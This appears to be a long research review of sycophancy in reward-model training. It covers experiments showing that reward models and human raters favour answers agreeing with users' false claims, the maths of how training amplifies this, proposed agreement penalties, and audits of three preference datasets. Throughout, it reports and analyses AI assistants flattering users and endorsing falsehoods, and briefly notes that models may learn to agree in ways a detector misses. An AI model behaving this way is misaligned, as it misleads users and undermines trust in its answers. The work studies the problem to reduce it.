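Sharma and colleagues also ran the misconception pairs through the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. This model, trained on human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness, scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right", 95% of the time. It usually scored the sycophantic answer below a correction that explained the mistake, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time.

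The 95% figure is weak evidence of agreement bias by itself, since one answer was a detailed, carefully selected paragraph and the other a single sentence with no reasons. The explained correction makes for a fairer comparison. But its 45% and the raters' 35% don't show that the reward model amplified their bias, because the reward model picks one answer per pair, as a majority vote does, while the 35% is an average over individual choices. If 40% of people preferred the sycophantic answer on every pair, a reward model that had learned this perfectly would rank the correction higher every time.

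The researchers then used the reward model to choose among 4,096 answers from the model they had told to deceive. On the hardest misconceptions, the chosen answer was sycophantic about 75% of the time. A selector that always chose a truthful answer when one existed would have chosen a sycophantic one about 25% of the time. So for roughly half of these misconceptions, the reward model chose a sycophantic answer even though at least one other answer clearly refuted the claim.

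Optimising against the same reward model increased some kinds of sycophancy but not others. The team measured three kinds: giving warmer feedback on text the user likes, shifting an answer toward the user's guess, and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. Choosing the best of up to 32 ordinary samples increased biased feedback but reduced the other two. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, biased feedback and repeated mistakes both increased, while shifted answers stayed about the same. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when that stage began, so Sharma and colleagues concluded that earlier training probably contributes as well.

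### What the human ratings rewarded

To look for the bias in the ratings themselves, the team analysed 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of hh-rlhf, a public Anthropic dataset of human choices between chatbot replies that also went into Claude 2's reward model. GPT-4 compared the two replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then predicted the rater's choice:

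P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is +1 if reply A has more of the feature, −1 if reply B does, and 0 if they are similar. Each α is that feature's weight in the ratings. The regression predicted 71.3% of unseen choices correctly, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data, so the 23 features capture much of what a reward model can learn from these ratings.

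No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors, even when the researchers left out parts of the data or hid other features, though an authoritative tone mattered more in some of these checks. A shift from 50% to 56% corresponds to an agreement weight of 0.24. In the earlier worked example, if nothing offset it, training on that weight would raise agreement from 10% to about 12% with β at 1, and to about 27% with β at 5.

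But the ratings also rewarded truthfulness, which usually counts against agreeing with the user when the user states a false belief. The 2023 version suggested that raters might prefer a sycophantic reply to a truthful one, but the final version does not. The feature for matching the user's beliefs also covers true beliefs, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues later found that the pressure toward agreement in such data is localised rather than uniform.

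The regression pools all the raters, so it estimates their average weight on agreement but doesn't measure how much they differ. That average may also come mostly from a few people. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which introduced the dataset, about 20 prolific crowd-workers supplied around 80% of the data at an early stage. If agreement weights had a standard deviation of 0.5 across people, the average of 20 raters would typically differ from the population average by about 0.11, nearly half of the largest effect in the regression.

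Anthropic told these workers that "lying isn't helpful" but did not expect them to check facts. It hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for lighter quality control. Unlike the raters in the misconception experiment, the workers chose between replies to messages they had written themselves.

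## Reward models trained on pooled labels, and what changes when people rate replies to their own prompts

How training changes an assistant depends on both the average preference for agreement, which is small in the hh-rlhf ratings, and how reward varies among the answers the language model would write. Shapira and colleagues derive this dependence mathematically and measure the reward tilt of several public reward models.

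### From reward to behaviour

The idealised training described earlier multiplies each answer's probability by e^(βr) and divides by Z, the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's answers. Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false claim and 0 if it corrects the claim. Shapira and colleagues prove that

change in the rate of agreement = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

Training raises agreement exactly when agreeing answers have a higher average e^(βr) than correcting ones, because that is when the covariance is positive. In the earlier worked example, the starting model agreed 10% of the time and one rater had an agreement weight of 1. The covariance is then 0.1 × 0.9 × (2.72 − 1) = 0.155 and Z is 1.17, so agreement rises by 0.155 / 1.17, or 13 percentage points, as before.

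The factor 0.1 × 0.9 is the starting model's variance. It is largest when the model endorses a particular falsehood half the time and close to zero when it almost never does. In that second case, a modest tilt has little effect, whoever the rater is.

When β is small, only average rewards matter, and agreement rises if the reward tilt, which the paper calls the mean reward gap, is positive. When β is large, the highest-scoring answers dominate, and agreement can fall even if the tilt is positive. Suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while 98% of corrections have a reward of 0 and the other 2%, which are exceptionally good, have a reward of 3. The tilt is +0.94. With β at 1, training raises agreement from 10% to 18%, but with β at 5 it lowers agreement to almost zero because the model shifts toward the exceptional corrections.

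### From choices to reward

The reward tilt comes from raters' choices between an answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects the user. Shapira and colleagues summarise those choices with a mixed-pair statistic, B. For each such pair, they take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing answer, then average over pairs. If the Bradley-Terry model describes the choices exactly, B equals the reward tilt.

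Averaging log-odds can favor correction even when agreeing answers win most comparisons, because a few strong preferences for correction can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. Suppose a user wrongly believes they can stop taking a prescribed medicine because they feel better. Nine in ten agreeing answers are vaguely supportive, and raters prefer each of these to a correction 60% of the time. The tenth tells the user to throw the pills away tonight, and raters prefer it only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers win 54% of comparisons overall. But the log-odds are +0.41 for a 60% chance and −4.6 for a 1% chance, so the average is −0.09 and the reward model scores agreement slightly lower than correction.

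This protects users less than it seems to. With the same rewards and β at 1, the covariance formula shows agreement rising from 10% to 13% after training. The model stops writing the reckless answer and writes more of the vaguely supportive ones. In this example, the negative tilt correctly predicts the direction of the change only when β is below about 0.1.

Shapira and colleagues use the choice probabilities of a whole population. The same algebra works with one rater's probabilities and gives that rater's own tilt, although the paper does not apply it this way. Under weak optimisation, a one-rater model raises agreement on a prompt if the rater's average log-odds are positive, and raises it more than the pooled model does if the rater's tilt is larger than the pool's.

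The substitution also shows that strong reactions to an answer differ from strong views held by a few people. Suppose instead that all the agreeing answers are alike, and that one rater in ten chooses them 1% of the time while the rest choose them 60% of the time. The pooled tilt is then +0.16 because of the flattening described earlier, while a model fitted only to a dissenting rater has a tilt of −4.6.

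In one respect, the theory suits a single rater better than a pool. A pool of differing raters doesn't fit the Bradley-Terry model, as Shirali and colleagues showed, and B can then have the opposite sign from the fitted tilt. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which B is +0.32 but the fitted tilt is −0.07. They also prove that a large enough B guarantees a positive tilt. If all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the fitted model is wrong by one percentage point on average, B has to exceed 0.11.

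The theory also assumes unlimited comparisons for every prompt. A company can approach that with enough raters, but a person rarely compares dozens of replies to one of their own messages. A one-rater model therefore has to extrapolate from that person's comparisons on a few other prompts, and the theorems don't cover this extrapolation.

### How often public reward models favour agreement

To measure the bias toward agreement, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from TruthfulQA and similar tests and added a mistaken user, who either tentatively suggests a wrong answer or disputes an answer the assistant has already given. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when instructed to support the user and 64 when instructed to be accurate. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, scored the 128 answers.

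Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user disputed an earlier answer. It was similar for all three reward models, though the largest has more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

With pooled human ratings, the tilt therefore favours agreement on many false claims but favours the correction on most. This counts against the extreme view that nearly everyone prefers agreement, at least on factual questions. Because the pooled tilt favours the correction on most prompts, fitting to one rater with an unusually strong preference for agreement could reverse it on some of them. If the pooled tilt already favoured agreement on every prompt, fitting to that rater could only enlarge it.

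The 30 to 40% figure is a share of prompts, so it doesn't measure how large the tilts are. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that it may also partly reflect style, because a model instructed to support the user may write more warmly or assertively as well as agreeing. A few prompts also contain no false claim, such as one in which the user asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue.

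The researchers then tested whether the tilt predicts behaviour. They divided the prompts by the sign of the tilt and applied best-of-N selection to answers from a different language model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts with a positive tilt and fell on those with a negative one. This result is partly expected, because the same reward model both defined the groups and chose the answers. But the test also shows that a tilt measured on one language model's answers carries over to another's.

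They also found that the second language model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it. But this may not be typical. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open language models on three sycophancy benchmarks after each stage of training. Training on preferences raised the sycophancy score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Before that stage, when the model had only learned to imitate example answers, it already had at least 92% of its later score in every comparison.

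These results limit how much the choice of raters can matter, since most of the sycophancy was there before preference training began. In the earlier arithmetic, with β at 1, individual fitting produced higher average agreement than pooling only when the starting rate was below 50%. In the benchmark closest to false-stance prompts, where a user argues against the model's correct answer, the scores before preference training were between 51% and 61%. If those scores are close to the starting rate, individual fitting would slightly lower average agreement relative to pooling, but still raise it for the users who like agreement most.

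### An audit with the style difference removed

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the leader of RewardBench 2, a widely used ranking. For each model, they kept only the multiple-choice questions on which it scored the correct option highest, then added a suggested answer from a user. Multiple-choice options differ little in warmth or length, so the results are easier to interpret than comparisons of freely written replies.

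When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favoured it between 24% and 63% of the time. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork model had the lowest rate, and the top-ranked model, also from the Skywork family, had a rate of 31%. DeBERTa, an older model, had the highest rate. But it also favoured the user's answer only 60% of the time when that answer was correct, even though it had scored the same answer highest before the user's suggestion. Part of its 63% may therefore be instability rather than a preference for agreement. Instability doesn't explain the result for the AllenAI model, which favoured wrong suggestions 58% of the time and correct ones almost always.

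In the audit, better reward models have less of this bias, but all of them have some. The audit is only indirect evidence about pools of human raters, because people and AI systems together curated the training data for the three Skywork models.

Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the bias. They averaged a reward model's internal activations separately over cases where the assistant agrees with the user's suggestion and cases where it disagrees, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction representing agreement. They then deleted the part of each activation along this direction. The same method substantially reduced other biases, such as one against answers that express uncertainty.

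The fix mostly failed for agreement. On one set of questions, it cut the best Skywork model's acceptance of wrong suggestions from 37% to 16%. But when that model had initially been wrong and the user supplied the right answer, acceptance also fell, from 57% to 17%. On school mathematics, the fix raised the AllenAI model's acceptance of wrong suggestions from 76% to 89%. In four of the five reward models, a linear classifier did little better than chance at telling agreement with a correct user from agreement with a mistaken one.

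Vennemeyer and colleagues found that language models represent genuine and sycophantic agreement separately in their later layers. This audit suggests that reward models do not separate the two. If so, a reward model fitted to one person who is usually right could learn to reward agreement even when that person is wrong, because their choices would mostly reward correct agreement.

### When the author of the prompt is also the judge

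Shapira and colleagues distinguish two reasons why raters might prefer an answer that endorses a false claim. A rater may like the answer for being supportive, even without sharing the user's belief, or may hold the same mistaken belief and so think the answer is correct. Someone who wrote the prompt is much more likely to hold the belief than a stranger. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture, but do not test, that author-coupled labelling, in which the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, produces more sycophantic reward models and assistants than independent labelling does.

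Suppose, as an invented example, that people who share a misconception prefer the agreeing answer 80% of the time, and everyone else prefers it 35% of the time. If 20% of independent raters share the misconception, the agreeing answer wins 44% of comparisons and the tilt is −0.24. If users with the misconception rate replies to their own messages instead, the agreeing answer wins 80% of comparisons and the tilt is +1.39. With β at 1 and a starting agreement rate of 10%, training on the independent raters' labels lowers the rate to 8%, while training on the users' own labels raises it to 31%.

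Pooling more users doesn't reduce the tilt in this example. Each label comes from someone who believes the claim in their own prompt, even if no two people believe the same falsehood. Author-coupling therefore raises the average μ, and pooling cancels only personal deviations from that average. A reward model fitted to a million users' ratings of their own chats would have the same tilt of +1.39 as one fitted to a single user's ratings.

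When a reward model is fitted to one user's ratings of their own chats, the rater is always the person who wrote the prompts. If a developer compares it with a pooled model trained on hired raters' judgements of replies to other people's prompts, the models differ both in the number of raters and in whether those raters wrote the prompts. A rise in sycophancy might therefore have nothing to do with fitting to one person. A fair test would train both models on people's ratings of replies to their own prompts, or both on ratings of replies to other people's prompts.

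Companies still have reasons to train on users' ratings of replies to their own prompts, since users ask about subjects that hired raters may not know. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes showing users pairs of replies from two different language models and training on their choices. The method uses each user's past choices to estimate how attentive they are, and discards labels from inattentive users. That should remove careless choices, but an attentive user who believes a falsehood or enjoys agreement could easily pass the filter.

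There is little evidence on the conjecture. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, participants rated sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality, both in hypothetical situations and in live conversations with an AI. A larger gap in the live study might have suggested that personal involvement matters, but both studies put participants in the user's place, so neither shows how an independent rater would respond. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the pressure toward agreement in preference data depends partly on how the labels were collected. This fits the conjecture but doesn't show that rating replies to one's own prompts is the cause.

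### "Agrees with me" and "is true as I see it"

Author-coupling also makes it hard to learn what a user's choices mean. A simple formula shows why. Suppose a user's preference for the agreeing answer, in log-odds, is

a(2c − 1) + w

where a is how much the user values accuracy, c is their confidence in the claim, from 0 to 1, and w is their agreement weight. When people state something in their own chats, c is usually close to 1, so the preference is close to a + w. The choices reveal the sum but not its parts.

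For example, one user might care a lot about accuracy and not at all about agreement (a = 2, w = 0), while another cares a little about accuracy and a lot about agreement (a = 0.5, w = 1.5). When rating replies to their own confident claims, both choose the agreeing answer 88% of the time. If they rated replies to somebody else's claim that they knew to be false, the first user would choose the agreeing answer 12% of the time and the second 73%. A few dozen such comparisons would easily distinguish the two users, provided that w is the same for other people's claims as for their own. But w may well be smaller for other people's claims, because agreement with a stranger isn't flattering.

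The distinction matters because the first user would presumably want to be corrected. They chose the false answer only because they thought it was true. If a reward model learns from this choice to favor agreement, the user will get an assistant they would reject if they knew more.

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study a more general version of this problem in *From Observation to Intervention*. In their model, a user repeatedly chooses among options with unknown success rates and learns from the results, but may misperceive them. An observer sees only the choices and tries to work out whether the user is biased. Suppose an option succeeds half the time, and a biased user mistakes 40% of its failures for successes. The option appears to this user to succeed 70% of the time, so the user behaves just like an unbiased user whose option really does succeed 70% of the time.

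Biechy and colleagues prove that for any fixed bias of this kind, an unbiased user in some other environment would make the same choices with the same probabilities, so more data cannot help tell the two users apart. In their simulations, classifiers given up to 800 choices identified the biased user 50% of the time, no better than chance.

The analogy with reward models is imperfect. The observer in this model doesn't know how often the options really succeed, and in the simulations an observer who also saw the results could tell the two users apart. A developer is similarly better informed on false-stance prompts, where the correct answer is known. But from that answer the developer can tell only that the user chose a false one, and still needs to know what the user believed. On questions of advice or taste, the developer may lack both a correct answer and knowledge of the user's beliefs.

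Intervening can sometimes reveal a user's bias. Biechy and colleagues consider an observer who makes an option fail repeatedly. An unbiased user gives up on it, while a user with confirmation bias, who discounts evidence against what they already believe, keeps choosing it. In simulations, 16 forced rounds or 27 rounds of free choice were enough to separate the two types fairly reliably. The test works because confirmation bias depends on the user's beliefs, so it can reveal nothing about a fixed bias. Whether observation alone can detect confirmation bias is still an open question.

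A constant liking for agreement is more like the fixed bias, so these results don't offer a ready-made test for it. The paper reports no human data, describes 16 failures in a row as too disruptive for real use, and says that fabricated outcomes should be prohibited. It recommends consented, low-stakes tests with counter-evidence that people can check. For agreement, a developer could show a volunteer solid evidence that their claim is wrong and then repeat the comparison. A user who values accuracy and accepts the evidence should switch to the correction, while one who mainly wants agreement should switch less often.

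### A penalty for agreement

Developers may not need to know why a user prefers agreement if they can stop the preference from affecting the assistant. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that endorses a false claim. They derive the smallest penalty that prevents training from raising agreement above the starting model's rate:

λ = max(0, (1/β) · log(m₁ / m₀))

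Here m₁ is the average of e^(βr) among agreeing answers and m₀ is the average among correcting ones. This method keeps agreement from rising with the least change to the trained model's behaviour in KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If all agreeing answers share one reward and all correcting answers share another, λ equals the tilt, or zero if the tilt is negative. In the medicine example the tilt was −0.09, but λ would be 0.30 with β at 1, because the formula accounts for the agreeing answers that training would favour.

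The penalty can vary by prompt, but Shapira and colleagues expect a single value for all false-stance prompts to be more practical. They did not test their version of the penalty, but they cite an earlier experiment in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

In principle, a developer could also set λ separately for each user. This is easier than estimating the user's tastes, because the formula needs only the scores that the user's reward model gives to agreeing and correcting answers. The developer could get these scores by running every personal reward model on the same set of false claims, without asking users for more ratings.

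Setting a separate penalty for each rater would matter if raters differ. For the three raters with agreement weights of 0, 1 and 2, the pooled model's penalty would be 0.87. Applied to their one-rater models, it would produce assistants that agree 4%, 11% and 26% of the time, so the rater with a weight of 2 would still get an assistant that agrees much more often than the starting rate of 10%. Individual penalties of 0, 1 and 2 would return all three assistants to 10%.

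The penalty depends on detecting agreement reliably, which is difficult when a user only implies a belief or an answer endorses it through selective framing. Training against an imperfect detector may teach the model to agree in ways the detector misses. The penalty also leaves the starting model's sycophancy in place, which is a serious limitation if Yang and colleagues are right that most sycophancy predates preference training.

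Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, tested a related approach in which the reward is a weighted sum of scores on separate criteria, such as accuracy, clarity and sycophancy. They fitted the initial weights to AI judgements. To score sycophancy, they removed the user's opinion from the prompt, generated new answers and checked whether the substance changed. This method needs no list of false claims, so it also works on contested questions. The fitted weights rewarded sycophancy. When the researchers penalised it instead, the trained models became substantially less sensitive to users' opinions, even on topics left out of training.

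Each model was trained on one reward for everybody, so the experiment doesn't show that the method works for individual users. But a reward with separate weights would let a developer personalise length, tone and detail while keeping the sycophancy weight the same for all users. In the other experiments, changing one weight left most other behaviour largely unchanged, which suggests that personalising some weights and fixing others is feasible.

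If users could choose the penalty themselves, those who most prefer agreement would be the most likely to turn it off, and those who hold a false belief could not tell when they needed it.

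## Three preference datasets with different raters

If nearly every pool of raters rewarded unwarranted agreement, any large collection of human choices should show it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, at Meta, looked for it in three public datasets with different raters and procedures: hh-rlhf, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, which Zhang and colleagues built to capture differences in people's values. (The same paper also studies AI-written grading rubrics and the effect of giving an assistant a profile of its user.)

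### How the study graded agreement

The researchers sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. This left 41,783 graded instances: 18,060 from hh-rlhf, 12,759 from Chatbot Arena and 10,964 from Community Alignment. An AI grader, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, placed each answer on a seven-step agreeability scale. The steps, scored from 0 to 6, are a strong challenge to the user, a soft challenge, a clarifying question, a neutral answer, an answer that omits a relevant concern, implicit validation and explicit validation.

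The grader also labelled each claim as valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, a matter of faith or values, or unverifiable. Using both labels, it could flag unwarranted agreement even when it was implicit. For example, if a user asks how vaccines cause autism, an answer that calls the science "complex and still debated" counts as agreement.

Three of the researchers labelled 299 answers by hand, and the grader's flag matched their majority view on 275 (92%). In all 24 disagreements, the grader flagged unwarranted agreement and the majority did not, so it probably flags too many answers. It also matched expert labels on 92 of 99 held-out examples.

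Those checks concern the yes-or-no flag. The study's main figures depend on the harder judgement of which of two answers is more agreeable. When the researchers repeated the grading with two other AI models, any two graders gave the same verdict on only 54% to 61% of pairs of answers. Random grading errors would make a real preference for agreement look smaller than it is.

### Preferred answers were slightly more agreeable

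Raters in Community Alignment choose from four answers at a time, so the researchers split each choice into three pairs, each comparing the chosen answer with one of the others. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures, excluding ties.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Gap (points) | More agreeable answer wins, without ties |
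|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hh-rlhf | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

Ties are the most common outcome in every dataset. They account for the difference between hh-rlhf and Chatbot Arena, since the more agreeable answer wins 59% of the untied pairs in both. Community Alignment still differs from the other two when ties are excluded, and it had the smallest gap under all three graders.

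The paper also reports that Community Alignment's raters chose an answer that was uniquely the most agreeable of the four 5.3% of the time. Someone choosing at random would do so at most 25% of the time, and much less if the top answers often tie, so the low figure is less striking than it looks.

### When agreement is unwarranted

Some of this agreement was warranted, so the next table breaks down some of the claims by validity and subject and gives the gap in percentage points.

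| User's claim | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1 | +12.1 | −3.2 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Unsupported, about the user's own character or abilities | too few | too few | −7.7 |

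The moral and interpersonal category covers messages such as one from a user who wants to punish a negligent landlord by posting bad reviews from several fake accounts. When the user's claim was invalid, Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

The individual slices are less certain than the totals. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report slices with as few as 101 comparisons and give no margins of error. With half the pairs tied, a slice of that size would have a margin of error of about ±14 points.

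Community Alignment's raters don't resist unwarranted agreement everywhere either. Among its US annotators, the gap on invalid factual claims was +10.1 points, although this rests on 375 pairs from about 125 choices. When users made an invalid claim but invited criticism, the gap was +4.1 in Community Alignment and −3.5 in Chatbot Arena, whereas Chatbot Arena's gap is usually the higher of the two.

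The yes-or-no flag covers all cases of unwarranted agreement. In hh-rlhf, raters chose a flagged answer over an unflagged one in 8.8% of pairs and the reverse in 6.4%. The figures are 10.9% and 8.8% in Chatbot Arena, and 6.6% and 6.5% in Community Alignment. The log-odds of choosing the flagged answer in these pairs are 0.32, 0.21 and 0.02, which roughly estimate each pool's average reward tilt. In the earlier worked example, with a starting rate of 10% and β at 5, these tilts would produce assistants that agree about 35%, 24% and 11% of the time.

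Raters reacted more strongly to answers that wrongly disputed a claim than to answers that wrongly agreed with one. In Chatbot Arena, answers that wrongly disputed a claim lost about three-quarters of their untied comparisons, while those that wrongly agreed won only 55%. So part of the general preference for agreeable answers is a reasonable dislike of being wrongly contradicted.

### How much room this leaves for individual fitting

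These results count against the claim that every pool of raters carries a strong bias toward agreement. In Community Alignment, the raters' shared preference for agreement is close to zero overall and negative for some kinds of claim. The bias of a reward model fitted to one of its raters could therefore differ from the pooled model's in direction as well as strength.

Whether it would differ depends on why the average is near zero. Perhaps each rater is nearly indifferent to agreement, in which case a reward model fitted to one rater would show almost no bias either way. Or raters who like agreement may offset raters who dislike it, as in the earlier example with weights of −1, 0 and 1. Both would produce the same gap.

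Even in the other two datasets, the average tilt is small enough for modest differences between raters to matter. Suppose raters' tilts are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, as assumed earlier for agreement weights. Then the share of raters who prefer the answer without unwarranted agreement would be about a quarter in hh-rlhf (average 0.32), a third in Arena (0.21), and half in Community Alignment (0.02). If the standard deviation were only 0.1, almost everyone in hh-rlhf would lean the same way as the pool.

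### Who wrote the prompts

The contrast may arise because people reward agreement more when they judge replies to their own messages, a conjecture called author-coupling. The datasets' collection procedures show how much of the contrast this could explain.

| | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the prompts | The rater | The rater | A language model for some opening prompts, the rater for all others |
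| Raters | A small group of US crowd workers | About 90,000 website visitors by January 2024 | 3,603 paid annotators in five countries |
| What raters had to choose | The more helpful and honest answer | The answer they preferred, a tie, or "both are bad" | The answer that best fitted their own preferences and values |
| Source of the answers | Anthropic's models | Usually two different models | One model, mostly under instructions to express diverse values |

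The hh-rlhf workers wrote the requests themselves, according to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, although Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe them as choosing "as if they had written the requests". Visitors to Chatbot Arena also write their own. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that the site deliberately supplies no prompts for this reason. Visitors also vote before they learn which models they are comparing, so a model's reputation can't sway them, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026).

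Community Alignment mixes supplied prompts with prompts written by annotators. Annotators opened their first conversations with supplied prompts and later ones with their own, and they wrote every message after the first in each conversation. The median annotator completed 26 conversations containing 67 comparisons, so at most about 39% of the comparisons were between replies to supplied prompts.

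That share is too small for author-coupling to explain the contrast easily. Suppose annotators had the same 8.6-point gap as Arena voters when judging replies to their own messages. For the overall gap to fall to 1.5 points, they would have to favour the less agreeable answer by almost 10 points on the supplied prompts. This assumes the graded sample has the same mix of prompts as the full dataset. Author-coupling could still contribute, but something else probably matters too.

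Raters may also write messages they don't believe or care about. In the adversarial part of its project, Anthropic suggested that workers test the model's honesty with nonsense, such as asking why machine screws are important when cooking pasta. A worker who asks that isn't hoping for agreement. Arena visitors come for their own reasons and may more often have a real quarrel or decision in mind.

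Comparing low-stakes and high-stakes claims gives this idea some support. The gap is larger for high-stakes claims in Chatbot Arena (16.3 points, against 7.8 for low-stakes claims) but smaller in hh-rlhf (2.9 against 12.5). Raters wrote the prompts in both datasets, so authorship alone can't explain the difference. Whether the rater has something personal at stake may matter more, but the instructions could also explain it, since Anthropic told its workers that the assistant should be especially humble on important or sensitive questions.

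### Other explanations for the contrast

A more varied pool might contain more people who dislike unwarranted agreement. Community Alignment recruited raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, while about 20 Americans supplied most of the early hh-rlhf data. But Chatbot Arena had by far the most raters, and its gap was still large, as we would expect if pooling preserves a preference that raters share.

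Language and nationality don't seem to explain the contrast either. The gap was only +0.7 points in the English-language part of Community Alignment. The paper gives no overall figure for US annotators, but their gap was positive in only seven of the 16 slices it reports. These annotators may still vary more in other ways than a small group of crowd workers.

Anthropic told its workers to be very careful not to reward false statements, whereas Zhang and colleagues told the Community Alignment annotators to rely solely on their own opinions and preferences. From these instructions alone, one would expect more unwarranted agreement in Community Alignment, not less. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that its annotators may have judged answers in a more value-sensitive way, which is possible but untested.

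The datasets also differ in subject matter. Community Alignment's supplied prompts exclude politics, misinformation and health, topics on which people might especially want agreement. Claims about the user's character or abilities appear in 37% of its graded examples, compared with 13% in hh-rlhf and 10% in Chatbot Arena. Comparing claims of the same type removes some of this difference. The gap on valid factual claims is still 4.1 points in Community Alignment and over 14 in the others, so the mix of topics is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

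The answers themselves may matter more. In Community Alignment, a single Llama model wrote all of them, usually several at once, with instructions to vary the values they expressed. Two such answers can differ about faith or family while agreeing equally with the user. Chatbot Arena often pairs a stronger model with a weaker one. When the user's claim is valid, the stronger model may win because the weaker one wrongly disputes it, which would widen the gap even if raters had no preference for agreement.

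The US annotators' choices on valid factual claims fit this explanation. Of these pairs, 80.4% tied, but the more agreeable answer won 59% of the rest, the same share as in the other two datasets overall. Community Alignment's small gap on these claims may mostly reflect how similar the answers were. Similarity explains the negative gaps less well, because ties can shrink a gap but can't make it negative.

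The datasets also treat weak preferences differently. Anthropic discarded comparisons where the worker chose the weakest preference available, and Arena visitors could declare a tie. Community Alignment's annotators had to pick one of four answers even when they hardly cared, and those choices pull the gap toward zero.

There are only three datasets, and they differ in all of these features at once, so comparing them cannot show which feature caused the contrast. A better test would have different pools of raters judge the same pairs of answers under the same instructions. Community Alignment also allows a partial test of author-coupling, because the same annotators judged replies to supplied opening prompts and to their own. Researchers would need to match the prompts by subject, because the supplied ones leave out some topics.

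### From labels to reward models

Bhattacharjee and colleagues audited the labels but trained no reward models on them, and a reward model may not reproduce the pattern in its labels. They warn that when a dataset is full of valid claims, its labels can favor agreement for good reasons, and a model trained on them can still learn to favor agreement in general. The audit by Fein and colleagues makes this more plausible, because most of the reward models they tested barely separated warranted from unwarranted agreement. Pooled labels with almost no preference for unwarranted agreement could therefore still produce a sycophantic reward model.

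The study also doesn't report gaps for individual raters. Its appendices divide the results by validity, subject, the user's openness to criticism and, for Community Alignment, language and country. A breakdown by rater is impossible for hh-rlhf because the public data doesn't identify who made each choice. Arena has little data per person, since visitors had cast fewer than three votes each on average by January 2024.

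Community Alignment does identify its annotators, but it has little evidence on each one. If the researchers drew the full 50,000 examples, about 22% contained a claim, which leaves the median annotator with about 15 relevant choices, or 44 pairs. Only 13% of pairs compare an answer that contains unwarranted agreement with one that doesn't, so the typical annotator has about six such pairs. By the shrinkage formula given earlier, with a standard deviation of 0.5, six pairs would recover about 27% of a person's deviation from the average. Researchers could still estimate how much the annotators differ as a group, since they can combine data from thousands of people.

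## How much people differ in wanting agreement

Averages from preference datasets don't show how much individual raters differ, or therefore how much difference fitting a reward model to one rater could make. Experiments in which people talk with more and less agreeable assistants give some idea, although most also report only averages.

### One choice among three assistants

The most direct test is the last experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. 500 US adults each described a personal situation they wanted advice about, then had a three-turn conversation with each of three unlabelled assistants. All three assistants ran on GPT-4o with the same instructions about tone and format. One had instructions to support the user's views. For the neutral assistant, a second pass removed validating language from each reply. The challenging assistant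 also received a hidden exchange in which the user asks it to point out flaws in their reasoning.

When asked which assistant they would most like to continue with, 273 of 500 people (54.6%) chose the sycophantic one. The reported test statistic implies that the other 227 split 125 to 102 between the challenging and neutral assistants, but it would be the same whichever of the two was ahead. So either about 20% or 25% of people chose the challenging assistant.

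People who chose the sycophantic assistant were more likely than those who chose the challenging one to say that theirs was the easiest to talk to, and especially likely to say that it understood them best. Those who chose the challenging assistant more often said it gave the most objective advice. The groups didn't differ significantly in how often they said their choice gave the most useful advice. Neither the topic nor the order of the conversations had a significant effect on the choice.

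One choice per person can't establish that tastes vary widely, even though the split looks that way. If all 500 people had exactly the same taste and chance features of the conversations decided who chose what, an advantage of 0.8 to 1.0 in log-odds for the sycophantic assistant over each of the others would produce the same split. There would then be no individual differences for a reward model to learn. At the other extreme, the split could also arise if everyone had a fixed favourite.

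Having people choose again on another day would distinguish identical tastes from fixed favourites. If tastes were identical, about 40% of people would choose the same style both times, compared with 100% if everyone had a fixed favourite. The reasons people gave aren't enough to tell which is true, because someone who picked the challenging assistant by chance would probably still describe it as objective.

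### Why other experiments find no demand for more sycophancy

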